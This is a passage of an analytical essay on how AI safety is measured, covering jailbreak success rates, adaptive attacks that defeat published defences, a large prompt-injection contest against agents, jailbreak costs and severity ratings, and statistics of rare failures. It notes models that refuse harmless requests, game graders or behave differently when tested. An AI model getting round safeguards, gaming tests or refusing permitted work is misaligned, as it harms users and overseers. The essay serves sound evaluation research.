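| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
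| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost identical attack success rates in the single-turn test. In the multi-turn test, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A company that compared only their single-turn results would have had no reason to prefer either.

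The two Grok rows describe the same model with one setting changed. With reasoning turned on, so that the model works through a problem before it answers, the multi-turn rate was almost 45 percentage points lower. Conley and Chang compared only outcomes, so the reason for the difference remains unknown. A release decision needs separate results for the two configurations, and a developer that changes the default setting after testing can no longer rely on the old figure.

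Conley and Chang treat the gap between the two tests as evidence that conversation exposes weaknesses that single prompts miss. That is plausible for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but all three Nova models had much lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test. Extra turns should not make an attacker less successful at the same goal, because the attacker could open with the same prompt that works in one turn. The Nova results therefore suggest that the tests differed in more than the number of turns. They appear to have used different requests. The multi-turn rate is also the share of attacks that succeeded, with nearly five attacks in an average conversation, rather than the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded. Since the two rates may not measure the same thing, comparing models within one test is safer than subtracting one test's rate from the other's.

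Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers believe that models need extra protection. The researchers disclose several limits of the study. They chose many prompts because they were difficult, and they tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might have. They also took the success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them, and they give no error rates for the people or software that assigned them. The largest differences in the table would probably remain with a more accurate judge, but several models had multi-turn rates between 11% and 14%, and their order could easily change if the test were repeated.

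Conley and Chang suggest that organisations review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, a rule that would have flagged eight of the 15 models. This would be an easy way to find models that deserve more attention, but it would not show which rate better predicts harm to users.

### Why a refusal rate can mislead

Construct validity depends on choosing the right thing to count as well as counting it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd rule that a response is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would agree on the score, but it would not measure safety.

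Refusal rates have a milder version of the same fault, because the useless chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect score. Anthropic's November 2026 post gives an example in which refusing also does harm. A person who mentions suicide or self-harm may need support or directions to human help, and a model that refuses every question on the subject would turn that person away. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company saying that declining to engage with someone in crisis "is, itself, a failure".

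Over-refusal, or rejecting harmless requests, also affects routine work. Anthropic wants a model to withhold instructions for a cyberattack but still explain how an organisation can defend itself, so it recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. If a new version of the maths tutor blocks slightly more jailbreaks but refuses to discuss probability because the exercise mentions gambling, a single safety score would show only the improvement.

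The way testers count refusals can greatly change a model's score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with safeguards that block some scientific questions, scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th. The higher score is more useful for judging what the model can do, and the lower one for judging how well the released product would serve a student who needs answers.

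Test prompts can also fail to represent the harm they are meant to cover. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and between 31% and 52% succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu's team had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of the answers counted as successes may have been reasonable.

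Tests that use single questions can miss harm, because a series of harmless-looking requests may add up to a harmful one. In an example from the Anthropic post, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and the conversation gradually turns into preparation for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends judging the whole conversation and failing the model if any response is inappropriate, Business Standard reports. This is closer to the harm that matters, but as with repeated attempts, a 20-message conversation offers more chances to fail than a five-message one, so testers have to report the conversation's length along with the attack success rate.

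A model may also score well without behaving safely. Anthropic notes that it may have seen the test questions during training, or may find a shortcut that satisfies the grading rule. New questions make prior exposure less likely. Expert reviewers can help catch shortcuts if they read enough complete answers to see what the judge scores highly.

Three years earlier, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many existing evaluations as limited indicators of a model's abilities or safety. The newer recommendations are more specific, and a developer could follow most of them now. The developer would still have to decide what a good answer looks like for each kind of harm, which takes subject experts as well as engineers.

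### Whether another team would get the same figure

A repeatable result may still be invalid, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. But a test whose result changes with every run cannot support a fixed limit.

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, puts numbers on repeatability and reproducibility. Both require the same method and identical items. For repeatability, the operator and equipment also stay the same and the tests follow within a short time, while for reproducibility each laboratory uses its own. The variances add:

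s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the total standard deviation. Two single results from different laboratories should differ by less than about 2.8 × s_R in 95% of cases.

If several laboratories run the same jailbreak test on the same model, their results might have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point within each laboratory and 4 points between laboratories. Then s_R would be √(1 + 16), or about 4.1 points, and two laboratories could report figures 11 points apart without either having made a mistake. A developer that saw only its own repeated runs would think the test far more precise than it was.

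The six laboratories in the 1981 fatigue study had to test separate pieces of metal, but an AI developer can give every laboratory an exact copy of the same model. The test method is harder to copy. Anthropic's post and Apollo Research's essay both warn that a question's format can change the score, as Ryan reports. The multi-turn test Anthropic recommends uses an AI model to play the user, so even one laboratory will get a different conversation each time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so a second team may not know what to reproduce.

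In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI's tests included jailbreaking. A competitor has little reason to be lenient, so this was a useful check on how each company presents its products. But it was not a reproducibility study, which would require both companies to run the same test on the same model. When two companies use different tests and get different results, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the tests.

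National AI institutes have come closer to the right design. In November 2024 the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a joint exercise on a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how to test together. The exercise covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages, but not resistance to jailbreaks, so it could not supply a value of s_R for an attack success rate. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

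AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, provides the standard method that such a study would need. Conley and Chang describe it as a set of more than 43,000 single-turn adversarial prompts in 12 hazard categories. A shared set of prompts removes one reason for laboratories to disagree, but the judge can still make errors. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that even a completely standardised test can mislead if the judge is less accurate on some models than on others. Every laboratory that used the same judge might then report the same wrong ranking.

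Two laboratories could separate these problems by running the same attacks on identical copies of a model, saving every conversation, and scoring each other's conversations as well as their own. If they scored the same conversation differently, the judging would be at fault. If they agreed on the scores but still reported different rates, the cause would be how they ran the attacks. They would have to plan for this before the first attack, because few teams save enough detail for an existing study to be reanalysed this way.

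## Testing against attackers who adapt

Two laboratories may agree on an attack success rate only because both used weak attacks. If each tries the same 500 old jailbreaks on the children's maths tutor and none works, their results match, but a pupil who invents a new jailbreak may still succeed. The third premise therefore requires testers to search as hard as the attackers in the threat model would.

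### What a failed search can show

A single tester who can repeatedly get prohibited content from the tutor disproves a developer's claim that no pupil can. If a thousand testers fail, the claim is still unproven, because they may all have missed the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude that attacking a defence can never prove it robust. The most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it and not succeed.

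One successful attack would not refute a limited claim, such as the claim that a pupil with one account and ten hours will succeed in fewer than 2% of sessions. Testers would have to show within those ten hours that the rate is at least 2%, so the claim also sets how hard they have to search.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Tests of such defences typically use a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not tailored to the defence. Nasr's team chose an attack to suit each defence and ran it with plenty of computing power.

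The study used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to a text are likely to help, much as attacks on image classifiers do. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work. Search methods keep the most promising attempts from each round and vary them. People wrote the fourth kind in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

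The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These five show the range of designs:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
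| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate program | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a hidden dummy request and compares the model's actions | 76% or 95% |

Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked, and 95% when the attacker knew its full design. Secrecy helped a little, but a developer can't rely on it for long, because employees leave and outsiders can learn a lot by experimenting.

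Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors in judging do not explain the results. A fairer criticism is that their attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. Against the screening programs, for example, the automated attacker could see the program's confidence that each input was an attack. The researchers also say they studied whether each defence could be broken, but not how much effort it took. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of rented computers within a day is not secure. A developer might reasonably accept such a defence against schoolchildren, but should not rely on it against a criminal group. The researchers do think screening programs are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

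The results also show that a failed automated search may prove little. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the human contestants between them succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. Since people had broken every case, the set works as a positive control for estimating how often the program finds a weakness that exists.

That estimate determines how reassuring a failure should be. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the system has a weakness, and d the probability that the search would find it. Then

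probability of a weakness after a failed search = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If testers are 90% sure that a weakness exists, and their search would find it 69% of the time, a failed search lowers their confidence only to 74%. A search that would find it 99% of the time lowers it to 8%. Developers seldom publish how likely their search is to find an existing weakness, so readers can't do this calculation for most safety tests. Even a measured detection rate may be too optimistic, because the positive controls used to measure it contain weaknesses that somebody has already found.

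Different methods can also give very different results with the same number of queries. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one of OpenAI's openly available models with several methods, each limited to the same number of queries. Human experts found 12 weaknesses, attack templates 18, an existing automated method 23, and the team's own automated method 47, so a developer that had relied only on the human experts would have missed most of them.

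This result seems to contradict the finding that people beat automated search, possibly because the two studies gave people very different conditions. A limit on queries favours a program designed to make good use of each one, whereas Nasr's contest drew on the ideas of hundreds of people. Wei and colleagues were also testing their own method, and the program that scored its results was right 89% of the time. Until someone runs a fairer comparison, a developer would be wise to use both human attackers and automated search.

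### Two thousand attackers and 22 models

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests, ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they faced.

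The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success. In one, contestants had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. They could address the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. An automated judge scored each attempt immediately, and AISI's experts could review appeals.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The organisers reported 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions instead. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. Success rates differed considerably between models, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. Yet contestants repeatedly got all 22 models to commit every kind of violation they were asked to produce. A buyer could use the rates to choose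 between models, but not to support a claim that any of them would not commit such violations.

OpenAI's o3 joined late, after the contestants had been practising on the other models for weeks, and the organisers thought this might have raised the success rate of attacks against it. Even with the same people and the same rules, some models can face more skilled attackers than others.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per violation, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they produced close to 100% on most models. Because the organisers had picked attacks that were known to work, these rates apply to someone who can get hold of a good collection of attacks rather than to a typical attacker.

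Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, so testers can use them as a demanding minimum test for a new model, but only if they keep the collection up to date. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model described in that report has entered one of the company's public bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting weaknesses.

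### Measuring the effort instead

If determined attackers always succeed eventually, an attack success rate near 100% no longer distinguishes a well-defended system from a poorly defended one. The time attackers need may still distinguish them. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers had found one in every system they examined.

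The report compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well, so attack success rate alone would not have shown the roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to find one.

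The improvement did not extend to all harms. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributed progress to developers' work on safeguards, since more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In May 2026 his team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier report, but the two figures concern different harms, so they don't show that defences got worse.

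Measurements of how long experts take to break a system also need error estimates, like those engineers attach to a part's fatigue life. If one expert takes seven hours, another might take two or thirty. AISI's experts learn from each system they break, which could make the next one look weaker than it is. A developer could learn more by giving several independent teams the same instructions and publishing all their times, including those of teams that gave up.

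Money is another measure of effort. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
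|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found for $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found for $14,200 |

The first two prices are strong evidence of weak safeguards, since anyone could spend that much. The other two results are less conclusive, because failing to find an attack does not show that none exists. FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking these models at "above $14,200", but that figure applies only to its own method, which used known techniques. Someone with a new idea might succeed for less. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

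### The bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both a user's messages and the model's answers. When Anthropic tested the classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, they reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, Business Standard reports. The company also paid people to look for new ways to get past them.

In the first of these bounties, which was by invitation, participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make that version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. After an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

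The thousands of hours that attackers spent without success in the first bounty therefore did not predict the result of the second. Anthropic had changed both the product and the group of attackers, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. The bounty hours are also hard to compare with AISI's, because a bounty adds up the time of hundreds of people, many of whom try the same things, while AISI's seven hours were the work of experts who do this for a living. A developer that advertises "3,000 hours of red teaming" should also state who did the testing.

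Later results are mixed. In its report, AISI attributes part of the rise in expert time from minutes to hours to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can find these jailbreaks, expert hours are no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is.

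### Why a safe can keep its rating

Makers of burglary-resistant safes have for decades sold them by how much effort it takes to break in. Any safe can be opened, so trained attackers at a testing laboratory work on one with a specified set of tools, and the laboratory rates it by how many minutes it withstands them. In the United States, for example, a TL-30 rating means 30 minutes of working time against common hand and power tools. An insurer can use the rating to decide how much cash a shop may keep in the safe overnight.

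An equivalent rating for a chatbot might be "seven expert hours to a universal jailbreak". The safe's rating stays useful because of three conditions that hold for safes but not for AI.

The shop's safe has the same design as the one tested in the laboratory, and its steel will be just as thick next year, but an AI system can change overnight. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers may change in response to feedback, and that it can adjust how many borderline requests they block. Such changes often help, because a developer can fix a weakness in every copy of a hosted system at once, which a manufacturer of safes can't do. But a test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. A developer could repeat the test after every significant change, though this would be expensive if experts had to do it each time.

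Safecracking tools, such as drills and cutting equipment, also improve slowly enough for a laboratory to keep a list of them. Attacks on AI can improve suddenly, as AISI's automated technique did, and attackers can use newer AI models to write them. A system that took an expert seven hours to break in January might take a program a few minutes in March, even though the system has not changed.

The most serious difference is that jailbreaks spread by copying. A burglar who learns how to open a particular safe still has to bring the tools and spend the time at every shop. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people only have to paste it. If n people share it, the effort for each is

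effort per attacker = effort to find the jailbreak ÷ n + effort to use it

If 1,000 people use an attack that took an expert seven hours to develop, the expert's work comes to about 25 seconds per person. The ten-minute result in AISI's comparison shows how sharing reduces effort in practice, because the expert used a weakness that someone else had already published. The Gray Swan contest suggests that copied attacks can also defeat models the original attacker never tried.

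An effort rating for AI would therefore need an expiry date, and it would have to lapse as soon as a working jailbreak became public. It would also need to cover what happens during the seven hours. A thirty-minute rating is useful for a safe if the alarm brings the police in ten. Similarly, seven hours of suspicious messages could give a developer plenty of time to suspend an account, if it notices them. Testers could measure this by attacking the live system with its monitoring switched on and recording whether they were caught before they succeeded. An attacker might still practise on a similar model at home or spread the attempts over many accounts, so the threat model would have to specify how many accounts the attacker has.

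Under those conditions, the third premise is achievable for a claim such as "an expert with one account will not find a universal jailbreak before we detect the attempt". The approach helps little with systems whose weights anyone can download. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer cannot monitor those users or repair their copies.

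### Grading the jailbreaks that testers find

Effort also says nothing about how much harm a jailbreak would do. AISI warns that its own measure counts whether a system complied, and does not check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a first version of a framework for rating individual jailbreaks by the danger they pose. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors give each one a score from 0 to 3 on four scales, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes as follows:

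| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do nothing that existing tools don't already allow | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
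| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may add little danger, because criminals already sell that service.

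Two assessors would probably agree at the extremes, because they can check whether a jailbreak is on a public website and test whether it works for two kinds of attack. The middle scores will be harder to agree on. If two people agree 80% of the time on each of the four scales, and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical scores on all four only 41% of the time. Some of those differences would not change the final rating, but others would move a jailbreak from one level to the next.

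Capability gain is likely to cause the most trouble, because an assessor has to know what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this in a similar draft framework from July 2026, using a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would be severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. Two competent assessors could reach different ratings because one knew of a tool that the other did not.

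Anthropic's draft also lets assessors raise the calculated rating if they think it understates the danger, though they may not lower it. This is sensible in an emergency, when a team must decide quickly what to repair, but it makes assessors less likely to agree on a rating.

Commercial interests may also cause severity ratings to differ. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are. As the head of FAR.AI, which reports such weaknesses, Gleave is a party to these disputes. Still, they show that a company and an outside researcher can disagree about how severe the same jailbreak is.

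Business Standard reports that the Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and has asked for comments by 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 until then. The trial would be a good opportunity to measure how closely raters agree, by having developers, government testers and independent researchers rate the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores. The raters should also record the date of each rating, because a jailbreak that scores 0 for ease of discovery will score 3 as soon as someone posts it online.

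## How much testing can show about rare failures

If a model responds safely to all 520 harmful prompts in a test, its developer learns that harmful answers are uncommon, but not how uncommon they are. The fourth premise requires a test large enough to bound the failure rate that matters in use, which may be tiny for a chatbot with millions of users.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all prompts of some kind. If testers draw n of those prompts independently, the model passes every one with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

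(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model produces no failures on n independent random test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 520 prompts with no failures, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million requests at that limit |
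|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column applies to requests like the ones in the test. If one user request in a thousand is of that kind, a million user requests would produce about six harmful answers at the 0.57% limit. The true number may be zero, since the test can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails five times in a thousand. A single failure among the 520 prompts would raise the limit to about 0.91%, so a developer can still state a useful bound after an imperfect result.

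Testers also have to decide whether to sample prompts or answers, because the same prompt may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, built from the model's most likely words, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

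An automated judge scored those answers, and with so many samples, even rare errors could inflate the success rate. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, that alone would make 63% of the requests appear to succeed. However, the same judge flagged only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. Unless the judge's error rate differs greatly between models, false alarms can't explain most of Llama's 74%.

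### How far a clean result should change a decision

An upper limit does not tell a developer how much more confident it should be after a clean test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two possibilities. One is that the model has an elevated harm rate, p_u. The other is that it has an acceptable rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half the elevated one. For a clean result on n independent prompts,

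likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

If the elevated failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a model with the elevated rate would pass all 520 prompts about 0.5% of the time, and a model with the acceptable rate about 7.4% of the time. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would, after a clean pass, multiply those odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.073. This lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 7%.

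The same clean result is much less informative about rarer harms, because either model would probably pass. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the models would pass 59% and 77% of the time, and a pass would lower the probability that the model has the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, a pass would lower it only to 49.3%.

The formula also gives the number of prompts a developer needs. To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, such as one tenth, it needs

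n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)], or roughly −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

This reproduces the sample sizes in Kaur's paper:

| Effect on the odds of an elevated rate | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of releasing an unsafe model compared with the cost of a needless delay.

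Kaur supposes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. If an elevated failure rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, even a full test with no failures can't halve the odds that the system has that rate. To cut the odds to a tenth, the elevated rate must be at least about one in 22,000. For harms that may be rarer than this, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

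A developer with more money could run larger tests. Angell's team collected more than three million answers from each model, though from only 313 requests. Kaur's result also depends on comparing one rate with half that rate. Comparing 1% with a rate close to zero instead would reduce the number of prompts needed for a tenfold change in the odds from 458 to about 230. Neither adjustment would make 520 prompts informative about a one-in-a-million harm.

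### Where ordinary benchmarks are enough

Kaur wrote the paper partly to oppose the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If a model passes every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the odds of a 1% harm rate fall more than tenfold. A product team would want to find and fix many harms this common before release. The team could therefore use a modest-sized benchmark to check that the maths tutor rarely gives rude answers, and look for different evidence that it never helps a pupil build a weapon.

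Comparing two models takes many more prompts than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur simulated this comparison for eight published test sets and found that the chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 15% to 59%. With AdvBench it was 23%, so a developer that saw no significant difference might well have made a real improvement.

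Kaur also reports that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, the clean result by about 14 to 1 and the single failure by about 7 to 1. Even one failure favours the lower rate because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three times. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to 1.

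The paper is a single-author preprint. Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary, since the zero-failure bound dates from 1983. There are few published estimates of harm rates for leading models, so Kaur had to assume the rates. The sample sizes follow from the formulas whatever the true rates are, but a benchmark Kaur judges adequate is adequate only if the harm is as common as Kaur assumes.

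### When 500 prompts count for fewer

All these calculations treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But people who write benchmarks often produce prompts by varying a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians allow for such clusters with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and ρ measures how closely results within a cluster agree, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if every prompt in the cluster gives the same result.

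Suppose testers write 500 prompts by making 25 versions of each of 20 templates, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is 500 / 3.4, or about 147. If ρ were 1, it would be 20.

Kaur warns against putting 147 into the rule of three, which would give an upper limit of 2%. The formula that produced 147 was designed to correct estimates of variance and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one template to another. With the same figures, this model gives a limit of about 1.2%, twice the 0.6% that a developer would report if it ignored the clusters.

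Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of them. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to a release decision, and readers cannot calculate it from the report.

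Adaptive attacks make attempts much more dependent on one another. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, has run one trial. If the expert starts with a bad idea, all 100 messages may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires another expert, or an automated attacker with a new random starting point, to start without seeing the first one's work. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting each message as a trial. By this standard, a contest with 1.8 million attempts contains far fewer trials than that, because contestants learn from their own failures.

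### Whether the test can tell safe models from unsafe ones

Counting a whole campaign as one trial might seem to make expert red teaming almost useless, but a good campaign can be worth thousands of prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, then

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

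Kaur's illustrative rates show how much depends on the difference between q₁ and q₀. The last column starts from even odds.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 50% |

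Every campaign in the table succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time. When the elevated harm rate is 0.1%, one failure by the campaign in the first row provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts. A failure by the campaign in the last row provides none, because that campaign succeeds equally often against unsafe and acceptable models. A high attack success rate is therefore little reason to trust a test unless the testers also report how often the same attack succeeds against a model they consider acceptable.

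Testers can measure q₁ with a positive control, such as a model with its safeguards removed or a fault planted in it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but rarely report how often their tests catch them. Measuring q₀ is harder because testers need a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. When every leading system has some known jailbreak, testers also have to define "acceptable". It might mean, for example, that an attack takes a long time, in which case the campaign needs a time limit.

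The controls need enough trials. Suppose a team runs ten independent campaigns against a faulty model and all succeed, then runs ten against an acceptable model and all fail. The 95% limits still allow a success rate as low as 74% against the faulty model and as high as 26% against the acceptable one. At those limits, one failed campaign against a new model divides the odds that it is unsafe by only about 2.9. This calculation also assumes that the new model responds to testing as the faulty model did, which may be wrong if it detects the test and behaves differently.

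### What engineers found with aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers had the same problem with computers that control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

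In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a period without failures. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

probability of no failure in a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. If the maths tutor had 100,000 clean sessions, there would be a 50% chance that the next 100,000 would be clean, but only a 9% chance that the next million would be. Engineers who wanted an even chance of a billion hours without failure would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

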